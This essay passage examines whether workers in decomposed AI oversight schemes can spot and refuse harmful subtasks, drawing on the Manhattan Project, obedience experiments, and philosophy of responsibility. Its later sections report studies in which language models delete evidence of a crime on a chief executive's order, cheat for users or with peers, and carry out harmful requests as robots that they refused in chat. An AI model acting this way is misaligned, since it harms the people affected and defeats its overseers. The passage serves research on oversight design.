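The worker with the appeal-form question could object because the question was about making a form harder to complete. Another worker, under the same colleague, was asked what share of claimants miss the appeal deadline. That figure might help the city keep just as many people from getting their money, but a worker who saw only the question would have no reason to suspect this. Workers can act as a check on a system only if they can see the harm in the piece they receive, and designers have a reason to keep the pieces small.

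### Low and high bandwidth

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes two versions of the worker's role in iterated amplification. In one, *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with an input. They can read as much of it as time allows, along with the results of any piece they delegate. The main requirement is that they try to be helpful.

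In *low-bandwidth oversight*, a worker may read only inputs from a fixed, finite list. The limit applies to the original question and to every reply from a helper. Workers can still pass longer material to one another, but they can't look at it.

A low-bandwidth worker reads roughly one sentence, though the list of possible inputs may be enormous. Christiano considers a limit of 10⁸ possible inputs fairly safe and one of 10³⁰ fairly unsafe. Saunders converts these limits to about 10 and 38 words of typical English, or 6 and 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale picture.

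As in security amplification, the limit is meant to protect workers from attacks, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument. If the list is finite, designers can at least try to verify that nothing on it would corrupt the worker, which nobody could do for everything a person might read in a day.

If the list is finite, a lookup table could also replace the worker. Saunders uses this as a test: if you doubt that many copies of a table could do a job, you should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could. A table gives the same reply to the same sentence whatever its purpose, and a low-bandwidth worker who reads the same ten words in a harmless project and a harmful one likewise has no basis for treating them differently.

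### What people notice when they see everything

People who see a whole task use knowledge they can't always put into words. Saunders argues that some of this knowledge can't be preserved when a task is divided into small pieces, so a low-bandwidth system would learn only the steps that people had made explicit.

Christiano thinks small steps can recover more than one might expect. He tried a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then backs this up with a claim about the angle at which two lines meet, and so on, until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed an honest debater could win quite easily. But a reader of Saunders's post objected that this works only for differences people can explain. Most people can tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people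 without being able to say how.

Some moral objections can be broken down into claims that different workers could check. For example, "this form is unfair" rests on "these people are entitled to money" and "they won't get it if they can't finish the form". Other objections start as unease. A caseworker may read a claimant's whole file, feel that the city has treated the person badly, and need another hour to work out why. A worker who reads only ten words lacks the context and time to do this.

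Another reader was more optimistic, and expected that when people prefer explicit reasoning to their own intuitions, the explicit reasoning is generally better by human values. That may be right, but low-bandwidth workers have to reason explicitly even when they would rather use intuition.

### The same limit stops good arguments

A limit on how much a worker can read applies whether or not a message is true. The same limit that stops a manipulative debater from using three pages to persuade a worker to sabotage a project also stops a colleague from using three pages to explain why the project will hurt people.

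Collman expects a restricted view to help in debate. Some formats split a debate into steps, and a judge considers each one separately. Suppose the judge is told to do X and to assume that the conclusions shown are true. One of those conclusions is "Don't do X", but the argument for it is elsewhere in the debate. Collman thinks the judge will probably do X unless the step being judged includes a persuasive argument against doing X.

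A judge who sees only "Don't answer this question" can't tell a sound warning from an attempt at manipulation. If the missing argument was Bob's plan to save the world, it is reassuring that the judge answers anyway. But suppose the judge has to decide which of two deadlines more claimants would miss, and a debater has shown elsewhere that most of those claimants would have won their appeals. The judge would see the same five words and still answer.

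A good reason can be short, such as "The city owes these people the money." But a worker who can't see the evidence has only the sender's word for it, and a manipulative debater could write the same sentence about a form that harms nobody. Workers who believe such messages are easy to manipulate, although ignoring them all would mean missing the true ones. Designers could have other workers check the claim and show the judge only their verdict, but the judge would then have to trust those workers, each of whom also saw only a fragment.

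The limit may not even provide the protection designers want. Collman is wary of claiming that 1,000 characters are too few for a superintelligent system to persuade a well-trained judge to break the rules. That is about 170 words, more than four times Saunders's upper figure.

### Who misses the deadline?

The worker who has to count missed deadlines could see three different amounts of the housing project.

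Workers who see only the subtask read "What share of claimants miss the appeal deadline?" They can't tell from this that anyone hopes to save money. A city planning to send reminders would ask the same question, and so would a charity that advises claimants. Workers who refused questions like this would nearly always be obstructing something harmless.

Suppose the worker also sees the parent question, "How could the city spend less on appeals?" When a claimant misses the deadline, the city saves any money it would have had to pay, so someone might use the figure to recommend a shorter deadline. But if late appeals take up a lot of staff time, a reminder letter would also save money. The worker now has a reason to ask what the figure is for, but hardly a reason to refuse.

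If the worker sees the whole tree, they learn that many claimants win their appeals, so the city should have paid them in the first place. They also see that a colleague has to list wordings that would make the form harder. Two of the five questions about appeals are about what stops people from appealing. This looks bad, but someone who wanted to remove those obstacles would need both answers too.

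The worker could decide between these explanations if the tree contained a question that only one of them required. "How many appeals would we avoid if the deadline were a week earlier?" would suggest that the city wants fewer people to appeal. "How many of the people who missed the deadline would have won?" would suggest that it wants to help them. The tree contains neither question. The colleague who wrote the five questions may not have decided what to recommend, and the city may use the finished report in a way that none of the 31 workers intended.

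The parent question also shows a worker only the context that the last split removed. For example, a worker who is asked which of two sentences takes longer to read might learn from the parent question that the sentences are for an appeal form that someone wants to make harder. With one more split in between, the worker would have to look two levels up to learn this.

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

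The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, divided its work in a similar way. The aim was to keep secrets from enemies rather than to withhold arguments from workers, but most workers still knew very little about what their work was for.

According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, about 10,000 young women operated the machines that separated uranium for the atomic bomb at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Moore's post for the US National Archives, also titled *The Calutron Girls*, describes how one of them, Ruth Huddleston, sat on a wooden stool for eight hours a day and adjusted knobs to keep a needle within a narrow range. She knew only that the work would help win the war.

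Workers couldn't easily combine what they knew, either. According to Y-12 (2014), people with a "D" on their badges could talk only to others with a "D", while people with an "A" could talk to anyone. The National Park Service reports that several of the women remembered colleagues who suddenly disappeared from their jobs, often for asking too many questions.

People at Oak Ridge still guessed what their work was for, and were often wrong. One man wanted to leave after two months because he had never seen smoke come out of two smokestacks and doubted that this was really a war job. The stacks were actually drawing air in. A woman in the laundry held clean uniforms up to an instrument all day and sent back any that made it click. She didn't learn until after the bombing that she had been checking them for radiation. There was also a rumour that Eleanor Roosevelt was building a model socialist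 community at Oak Ridge. Anyone who had refused to work because of a guess like these would have been objecting to something that wasn't happening.

Keeping the operators ignorant doesn't seem to have made them worse at the job. The National Park Service says they ran the machines more efficiently than scientists did, partly because they reported problems to a supervisor instead of trying to fix them. Designers of a decomposed system might well want workers like this. But operators who don't know what the plant is for can't judge whether it should exist, however well they run the machines.

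After the United States bombed Hiroshima, Huddleston found out what she had helped to make. She was glad to have helped end the war, but Moore quotes her as saying she "kept thinking I had a part in killing those people". Still, she might not have refused the work if she had known. In the recollection that the National Park Service quotes, she says she still doesn't like the idea, but that somebody has to do it.

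The physicist Joseph Rotblat saw far more. He came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944, and he knew what the project was building. He had agreed to work on it only because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from 1989, he recalls attending a council every other week, mainly for the heads of sections.

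He also lodged for a time with James Chadwick, who led the British team. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, came to dinner. According to Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then allies of the United States and Britain. In the interview, Rotblat recalls that Chadwick told him that October that intelligence reports showed Germany wasn't working on a bomb. Rotblat decided to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

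Rotblat already knew what the bomb was when he joined the project. His view of the bomb's purpose changed because of what he learned in two private conversations that weren't part of anyone's assigned work. He might not have found this information in a complete list of the project's tasks.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so Rotblat agreed with Chadwick to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His superiors knew about his objection, but colleagues who might have shared it thought he was leaving for family reasons.

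Rotblat's departure was probably more complicated. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and a diplomatic row over French scientists had given Chadwick a reason to remove everyone who wasn't British from his team. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, the historian Stan Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark, so the news about Germany probably mattered more. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit how many scientists heard this news so that they would keep working. If so, he was withholding a fact that might have given them a moral reason to stop.

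Scientists who knew the Manhattan Project's goal rarely left because of it. The Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) says the project's top scientists generally knew they were building an atomic bomb, and the museum describes Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left for moral reasons.

### What it costs to show workers more

Like people, AI models have difficulty recognising a harmful task from one fragment. They have helped with harmful work when it was split into harmless-looking parts, though they would have refused the whole task.

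The simplest remedy is to state a purpose with each subtask. A worker might read: "Which wording would make the appeal form harder to complete? The city wants the list so that it can remove such wording from its own form." By Saunders's conversion, there are more than 10²⁰ possible inputs of this length (26 words), a range in which Christiano didn't know whether attacks would start. So even one sentence of explanation removes much of the protection that short inputs provide.

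The worker also can't check whether the stated purpose is true, because someone who wanted to make the form harder could attach the same sentence. Even a true purpose can be useless if it is as vague as helping to win the war. Stated purposes may be more valuable as a record. If the city later makes its form harder, anyone can compare the new form with what the worker was told and see that somebody lied or changed their mind.

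Designers could instead show workers every question above their own. In a tree with ten levels below the top, a worker at the bottom would read ten extra questions, perhaps 100 words, in less than a minute. But this is far more than 38 words, and it would still leave out the neighbouring questions, so the worker who counts missed deadlines wouldn't find out about the list of confusing wordings.

A reviewer who reads the whole tree would find out whether the task is harmful. For the housing project, reading all 31 questions and their answers might take half an hour. For the tree with 12,207,031 workers, one minute per worker would take about 100 working years, so the reviewer would have to rely on samples or summaries, and whoever wrote the summaries could leave out the part that revealed the harm.

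The reviewer would also be exposed to everything that designers wanted to keep away from the workers. In a discussion of a similar problem, one reader of Saunders's post suggested using a high-bandwidth system to design a low-bandwidth one, which people could then check. Another replied that an attack that corrupted the first system might survive in the design and corrupt the people who checked it. A possible answer was that a smaller tree might be safe enough, for example if 10¹⁵ workers could produce a good design and attacks became likely only at around 10²⁰. By the same reasoning, a reviewer might be fairly safe with the housing project but not with a much larger one.

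Relying on one reviewer also gives that person a great deal of power. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves was the only person who knew about the entire Manhattan Project, and he controlled its pace, priorities and direction. He also wanted the bomb. Similarly, a reviewer employed by the city might read all 31 questions and see nothing wrong with a harder form.

Los Alamos was more open than the rest of the Manhattan Project. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings because he thought scientists needed to exchange ideas to solve difficult problems. Workers in a decomposed system might also do better work if they met to discuss the whole project, and the worker who counts missed deadlines could learn about the appeal form there. But a misleading argument made at such a meeting could reach all of them at once.

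## Do people refuse when they can see the harm?

Showing workers more of a task only helps if some of them act on what they see. Psychologists have studied this by having someone in authority ask people to do something wrong and counting how many comply.

### Milgram's experiments

Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he told them was a study of memory. Each man played a teacher and tested a learner in another room on pairs of words. The teacher had to give the learner an electric shock for each mistake, raising the voltage each time. The generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner worked for Milgram, and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four set replies, which began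 with "Please continue" and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

In Milgram's experiment, 26 of the 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. The other 14 stopped earlier, but none before 300 volts. When Milgram described the experiment to a group of students beforehand, they guessed on average that about 1% of people would go to the end.

He then changed the arrangement many times. Each of these four versions had 40 participants:

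| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The experimenter is in the room and the participant gives the shocks | 26 |
| The experimenter gives his orders by telephone | 9 |
| Two other teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 |
| The participant reads out the words and another teacher gives the shocks | 37 |

The last version is the closest to a decomposed task. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram reports that the people who only read out the words put the responsibility on the man who pulled the switch. All 31 workers in the housing project could similarly put the responsibility on someone else, because none of them changes the appeal form. The worker at the bottom only lists some wordings, and the worker in the middle only asks for the list.

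However, these participants also sat with a colleague who gave every shock without complaint, and the version with two rebels suggests that colleagues' behavior has a large effect. The smaller role may therefore explain only part of the difference between 26 and 37.

Kilham and Mann (1974) tested the role more directly, with students at an Australian university. Some participants passed on the experimenter's orders and others carried them out. Of those who passed on orders, 54% continued to the end, compared with 28% of those who gave the shocks. If the same holds in a decomposed system, the workers at the bottom will be more likely to refuse, even though they see only a fragment of the task. Workers in the middle know more about what a question is for, but will find it easier on the conscience to pass it down than to answer it.

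Splitting a task also increases the number of people who could refuse. Suppose six helpers can all see the harm, and each independently continues with probability 37/40. All six will continue about 63% of the time, slightly less often than Milgram's lone participants did. But a system that passes a refused piece to someone else needs only one willing person for each piece, so the extra chances to refuse may make little difference.

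Many workers in a decomposed system would work remotely, as in the telephone version of Milgram's experiment. Far fewer people obeyed in that version, but some disobeyed covertly. Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, describes participants who assured the experimenter that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. If the memory study had been real, its data would have been false, and the experimenter would not have known.

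### What the shocks measured

Critics have questioned whether the participants believed the shocks were real, since a university was unlikely to let them electrocute anybody. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed that the learner was in pain, and another 24% had some doubts but thought he probably was. Those who fully believed were more likely to stop. The experiments may therefore overstate how many people would continue if the shocks were real. Recordings also show that the experimenter sometimes went well beyond his four replies and argued with people who wanted to leave.

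The familiar 65% figure comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. Across 21 versions, with 740 participants, about 44% gave the maximum shock. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reports that obedience in other researchers' replications ranged from 28% to 91%, with no clear trend over time.

Later replications have mostly stopped early, to spare the participants. Discover's *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever* describes one by the psychologist Jerry Burger, who ended the experiment at 150 volts and repeatedly reminded people that they could leave. In his main condition, 70% were ready to go on past that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. A Polish team led by Dariusz Doliński reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 participants went as far as its cut-off. Most of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts went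 to the end, so Burger's result is probably also evidence of how people would behave at higher voltages, though nobody can check this.

Researchers also disagree about why people continued. *Working Toward the Experimenter* argues that they identified with the experimenter and wanted to help him reach his goals, rather than passively obeying him. The bluntest order worked worst, which fits this account. In Burger's replication, nobody continued after being told they had no other choice.

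The difference matters for designers who hope to recruit committed staff. On the older view, workers carry on because someone with authority tells them to, so designers could get more objections by pressuring them less. If the newer view is right, the people least likely to object are those who believe in the project. People who joined an AI laboratory to make AI safe might continue with a harmful task because they trust the laboratory's aims.

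### A chance to report the experimenter

Milgram's participants could stop, but he gave them no way to complain. In 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange published an experiment that gave participants one. An experimenter at a university in Amsterdam told 149 students, one at a time, about a study of sensory deprivation in which earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. He said he wanted to repeat it and asked each student to write a message urging friends to take part. The message had to be enthusiastic and leave out the risks. He then left the student alone with a computer, a mailbox and a form for reporting unethical research to an ethics committee.

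Of these students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused, and 9% reported the study. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, only 4% thought they would have complied, and nearly two thirds said they would have reported it.

Designers therefore shouldn't estimate how many workers will object by asking them in advance what they would do. The 9% figure is also low given how easy it was to report. A student only had to tick a box and post the form, with no job to lose and no supervisor watching.

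The same researchers had found much more resistance two years earlier. In *Defying Unjust Authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) ordered people to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to a man, one each time he failed part of a test. Only 30% followed the orders to the end. The two experiments differ in several ways, so we can't be sure why the results differed. But people in the earlier one had to insult the man directly, and had 15 chances to reconsider. The Amsterdam students wrote one message, and any harm would come later, to people who weren't there. A worker who receives the question about the appeal form is in much the same position as those students.

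### Cheating on someone else's behalf

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Two of the studies compared people with language models. One person wrote instructions for a task, and either another person or a model carried them out. In one task, the agent reported the result of a die roll, and a higher number earned more money. In the other, it declared income for tax. The human agents could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted.

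People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. But when the instructions were completely dishonest, such as "please cheat for the maximum", people complied 42% of the time in the die-roll task and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax game, people complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 were also more compliant than people.

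Most people refused an instruction to cheat, even though refusing cost them money. Resistance was much higher than in Amsterdam. One likely reason is that the instruction openly asked for cheating, so nobody had to work out that something was wrong. There was also no experimenter in the room who wanted them to go ahead.

If a dishonest plan needed five people and each complied with probability 0.42, all five would comply only about 1% of the time. Five copies of GPT-4, each complying with probability 0.93, would all comply about 70% of the time. Both figures hold only if the five decide independently, which is doubtful for people who share an employer and even more doubtful for copies of the same model.

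Köbis and colleagues also studied the people who write the instructions. When people reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they told an AI system exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a goal on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", between 12% and 16% were honest. *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares setting such a goal to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

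A worker who splits questions is in this position all the time. Someone who would never ask a model to trick claimants might still ask it to minimise what the city spends on appeals, and use whatever it produces. If so, replacing the workers at the bottom with models would remove the people who object most often, and could make the workers above them less careful about what they ask for.

The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was a sentence in the user's own instructions that explicitly forbade cheating in the task. General encouragement to behave ethically did little. Such a sentence is of limited use here, since someone who wanted the model to cheat would leave it out.

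### Newer models

Results from language models newer than GPT-4 vary widely between models. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in January 2026. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, confronted the chief executive, and was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model to delete the employee's messages.

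The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs, or about 66%. The similarity to Milgram's 65% is a coincidence. His figure comes from 40 men who each decided independently, whereas the 160 runs came from 16 models, 11 of which did the same thing in all ten of their runs. Seven of those always deleted evidence and four never did. Only GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time.

The best models of late 2026 resist pressure well when it comes from a colleague rather than a boss. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) put 18 models in small teams with a scripted teammate. When the teammate repeatedly pushed for an unsafe shortcut, the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 93% to 98% of the tests. When the teammate falsified a result and asked them to go along, these models reported it every time. Two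 weaker open-weight models passed fewer than 60% of each kind of test.

The 100% is far higher than the 9% of Amsterdam students who reported the experimenter, but Wu and colleagues didn't test any people, and their tasks may have made the misconduct easier to recognise. The same models were worse at dealing with misconduct that had already happened. When they took over work from a weaker model that had cheated, their pass rate was 81%, compared with 97% when nothing was wrong. In a decomposed system, the worker who combines other workers' replies faces this problem whenever one of those replies is covertly dishonest.

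Some recent models cheat without anyone asking them to. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) studied seven models in 420 teams of AI agents. Whatever their teammates wrote, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more like Milgram's participants because it followed its peers. It cheated 78% of the time when a teammate posted nothing, 45% when the teammate was honest, and 98% when the teammate cheated.

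A model's refusals in conversation may also be a poor guide to what it will do when it can act. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, published in October 2026, models refused between 73% and 84% of harmful requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they were controlling a robot. On a physical robot, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused nothing in 201 trials, although they had refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text. To find out whether a model will object to the appeal-form question, designers should therefore ask it during a real task, as they would have to with a person.

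### AI data workers who declined

Outside the laboratory, a few groups of people who produce training data have refused part of the work. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had asked the staff who train its chatbot, Grok, to record videos of their own faces so that Grok could learn to interpret and produce facial expressions. Some staff declined because they worried about how xAI might use their likeness. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI had told employees the recordings were a job requirement. The project went ahead, and it isn't clear what happened to the people who declined.

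These refusals were open, but they may not all have been conscientious. Someone who refuses for fear that their face will appear in a fake video is protecting themselves. Others may have objected to what such a system could do to the public, and would have refused for that reason alone. The reports don't show who refused for which reason.

One objection at Sama, a company that labels data for AI developers, was to the task itself. TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama had begun collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI in February 2022, some of them illegal under US law. According to Sama, its team in East Africa raised concerns with executives right away. Sama then ended the project and gave notice that it would end the rest of its work for OpenAI. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and it had never meant Sama to collect the illegal images.

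The objection stopped the task, but it also hurt lower-ranking workers. About three dozen Sama employees had been labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI to train a filter to recognise it. When the contracts ended, most of them moved to lower-paid work, and others lost their jobs. Some of them may have had nothing to do with the objection. Their work was also meant to make OpenAI's products safer, so we can't assume that stopping it did more good than harm.

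We can't calculate a refusal rate from these cases. Nobody has published how many data workers have received a task they thought was wrong, and refusals mostly make the news when a group of employees refuses a famous company. An online pieceworker who dislikes a task can often skip it or log off, and the client may never learn why. Data workers who need the money also have a stronger reason to comply than students who have given up an hour for an experiment.

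### What the oversight experiments recorded

Researchers have tested decomposition and debate on people for several years, so they could have noticed workers who departed from instructions. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran experiments around 2019 in which people worked on small pieces of a larger problem without seeing the rest. OpenAI held debates between people on physics questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated the answers to questions about short stories in front of judges who couldn't read the stories, and the judges were right 84% of the time. In the more recent experiments by Shi and colleagues, people answered questions alone or with help from an AI model.

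No published account of these experiments describes a participant who departed from the instructions on principle. This is weak evidence that people wouldn't, because the tasks, which included physics problems, gave them little to object to. The most questionable thing the researchers asked for was dishonesty, since somebody has to defend the wrong answer in a debate, but everyone involved knew that one of the debaters was doing this.

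The experiments would also have missed most covert deviation. If one of the judges in the short-story debates had deliberately chosen the wrong answer, the researchers would have counted that verdict among the 16% that were mistaken.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give the appeal-form question to several hundred people who do paid work online, and vary how much of the housing project each person sees. Some could have a button for declining and a box for reasons. To estimate covert refusal, they could ask a separate group to find wordings that a charity should remove from a form, which is the same problem with a purpose few people would object to. If the people working for the city found far fewer, some of them were probably holding back.

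### How many would refuse the appeal-form question?

Any estimate is partly a guess until someone runs that test. The worker at the bottom of the housing project answers one short question, the claimants are absent, and somebody else would have to change the form. Only 3 of Milgram's 40 participants stopped in a comparable role, and 23% of the Amsterdam students refused or reported the study. So perhaps 10% to 25% of people who understood what the list was for would openly refuse. If the system asked five such people and they decided independently, the chance that at least one refused would be 41% to 76%.

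The share could be much higher if the question left no room for doubt. Most of the people in the *Nature* studies wouldn't cheat on request, and a worker who read "Help us cheat these claimants out of their money" would be in a similar position. The share should be lower among people who admire the project or depend on the wages. It would also change a lot if other workers heard about the first refusal. These figures leave out covert refusals, which may be more common among people who work remotely and expect trouble if they object.

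Designers would struggle to identify likely objectors in advance. The Amsterdam experiment found no significant personality differences between the students who complied, refused and reported. Women obeyed less often than men in Kilham and Mann's experiment, but Blass found no such difference in nearly all the other studies that compared them. Chicago Booth Review describes surveys by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which concern for others and loyalty were linked to how people responded to wrongdoing at work. Participants expected organisational factors to matter more than they did. But surveys rely on what people say about themselves, which can be unreliable, as it was when only 4% of students expected to comply.

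Designers can more easily find out which models will object than which people will, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. If designers gave the question to five different people, at least one would probably object about half the time or more. With five copies of the same model, often either all five would refuse or none would.

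## Should a worker put conscience before the task?

Even if designers knew how many people would refuse the appeal-form question, they would still have to decide whether those people were right. Philosophers have long discussed similar cases, mostly involving soldiers, officials and doctors. Some of their arguments apply to decomposed systems better than others, mainly because a soldier or a doctor usually knows what the job is for.

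### What the human is there for

One argument for conscience starts from the designers' own reasons for including people:

1. Designers include people because nobody can write down everything that people value.
2. A worker who notices that a task is wrong is using the judgement the designers wanted.
3. So designers who train workers to ignore such judgements throw away part of what they included people for.

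Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. If the worker would refuse to trick claimants after thinking it through, her refusal is part of that judgment, and a system that lists the confusing wordings anyway does not model her accurately.

The best reply is that her enlightened judgement is the answer at the top of the tree, which she reaches by consulting many copies of herself. A copy at the bottom who balks after reading ten words is acting on a first impression. Christiano also expected HCH to reflect a person's judgement, at best, only if the person was suitably prudent and wise, and a prudent copy might well assume that the copy above knew more than she did.

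This is a good reason not to act on a first impression. But if the copies at the bottom don't report their doubts, the copy at the top will make her judgement without knowing about them.

### Answerable for one piece

Conscience also matters because people remain answerable for what they help to do. As in Milgram's experiments, each worker in the housing project can shift responsibility to someone else, and the council can say that it only followed the workers' advice. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

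In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that we can hold individuals responsible more often than people assume. On the standard view, someone is responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Workers in a decomposed system can offer an excuse under each condition.

Workers who carry out a harmful task can say that somebody else would have done it anyway. This is often true in organisations, where one person can easily replace another. But if it excuses the worker at the bottom, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same.

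Workers can also say that they didn't know. Thompson accepts this excuse unless the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. The worker who counted missed deadlines has a good excuse, and a better one than the worker who read "harder to complete" and chose not to wonder why.

Or they can say they had no choice, which usually means they disliked all their options. Thompson compares this to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. A worker who would lose a day's pay by refusing still has a choice, though we might blame them less for making the wrong one.

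In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Applbaum considers another excuse, using the example of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson executed people for the king, then the king himself, and later revolutionaries. A defender might say that Sanson didn't kill anyone, because he was only carrying out sentences. Applbaum answers that describing an act as carrying out a sentence doesn't stop it from also being a killing, so we can still ask whether Sanson should have done it. Similarly, a worker may have answered a question about readability and also helped to keep people from their money.

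A defender of faithful execution can accept all this and reply that it amounts to little for one worker. Braham and van Hees distinguish a *responsibility void*, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from *fragmented responsibility*, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the housing project looks fragmented. The worker at the bottom is responsible for a list, the worker in the middle for asking for it, and the council for the form. A review of Thompson's *Restoring Responsibility* reports his view that we should judge low-level officials by what an average official could have achieved in the circumstances. A worker with one sentence and ten minutes could have asked what the list was for or declined to write it, but probably couldn't have done much else.

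Thompson puts more weight on the people who design an organisation. He wants named overseers who are independent of those they oversee and know the organisation well, though he admits that people often gain this knowledge by becoming less independent. If a decomposed system had good overseers, a worker could reasonably leave more to them. Without such overseers, the excuse that someone else is checking the whole task would be false.

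### Wrongs that need many people

The argument with the highest stakes comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), Forethought's report on how a few people might use AI to seize control of a country. The report treats human reluctance to follow unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and these people can refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that always obeyed would no longer need anyone's consent.

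One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals didn't stop the dismissal, but they turned it into a public scandal, and Nixon resigned the following August. A refusal can matter even if someone else does the work, provided people hear about it.

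Decomposition could weaken this check because workers who see only fragments don't know what they could refuse, and because distillation may eventually replace the workers with models. Forethought expects AI systems to have much less context than people by default, which makes them easier to fool. A person allowed to read only one sentence is in a similar position.

The report also considers training AI systems to follow the intentions behind their written rules. It warns that this would give far too much power to the rules' writers, who might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text. Faithful execution gives similar power to whoever writes the subtasks. But the report also identifies dangers in letting AI systems decide for themselves what the rules reasonably mean, for example when someone finds a loophole.

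The argument from power faces several objections. Unlike soldiers ordered to storm a parliament, a worker asked for ten words about a drone part can't see what they are helping to do. The need for soldiers' cooperation was never a fully reliable check either, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces out. People also refuse to do things they ought to do. In 2015, a county clerk in Kentucky refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court had ruled that they could marry.

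Designers might also build the check into other parts of the system. Forethought recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups and that dangerous uses require approval from several people. This would be more consistent than relying on whoever receives a fragment of the task. But Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to taking power. Changing the consciences of thousands of people is harder, which is a reason to keep some human workers in the system even if they are bad at deciding what to refuse.

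### The case for doing the task

Supporters of faithful execution can offer four reasons for a worker to put the task first:

1. Nobody gave the worker a mandate to set the system's aims.
2. The worker usually knows less than the designers.
3. Workers who follow their consciences make the system less predictable.
4. The worker could have declined the job.

The point about mandates is strongest when the client is a democratic government, because voters can remove a council that treats claimants badly but not an anonymous worker who rewrites its policy. John Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people living under reasonably just institutions should comply even with some unjust laws, as long as the injustice stays within certain limits. He still allows *conscientious refusal*, which means openly disobeying a direct legal order on grounds of conscience, and defends people who refuse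 to fight in an unjust war.

On this view, the worker would have to judge whether a harder appeal form goes beyond the ordinary injustice that citizens put up with. An extra page probably doesn't, but a form the city designs to stop people from claiming money the law gives them may. A private company has a weaker claim on the worker's compliance than a council does, because it has a contract with the worker but no mandate from the people its products affect.

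A refusal also doesn't set the system's aims. A worker who says "I won't write this list" leaves the city free to find someone else. The objection that the worker has no mandate is much stronger against reinterpretation and redirection, where the worker decides what the city gets. It is stronger still against covert deviation, because the city doesn't find out that anyone has decided anything. Rawls calls covert disobedience *conscientious evasion*, and his example is secretly breaking a law that required people to return escaped slaves. Few people today would condemn that, so covert deviation isn't always wrong. But the injustice in that example is far greater than that of a confusing form, and open refusal might have exposed the person in hiding.

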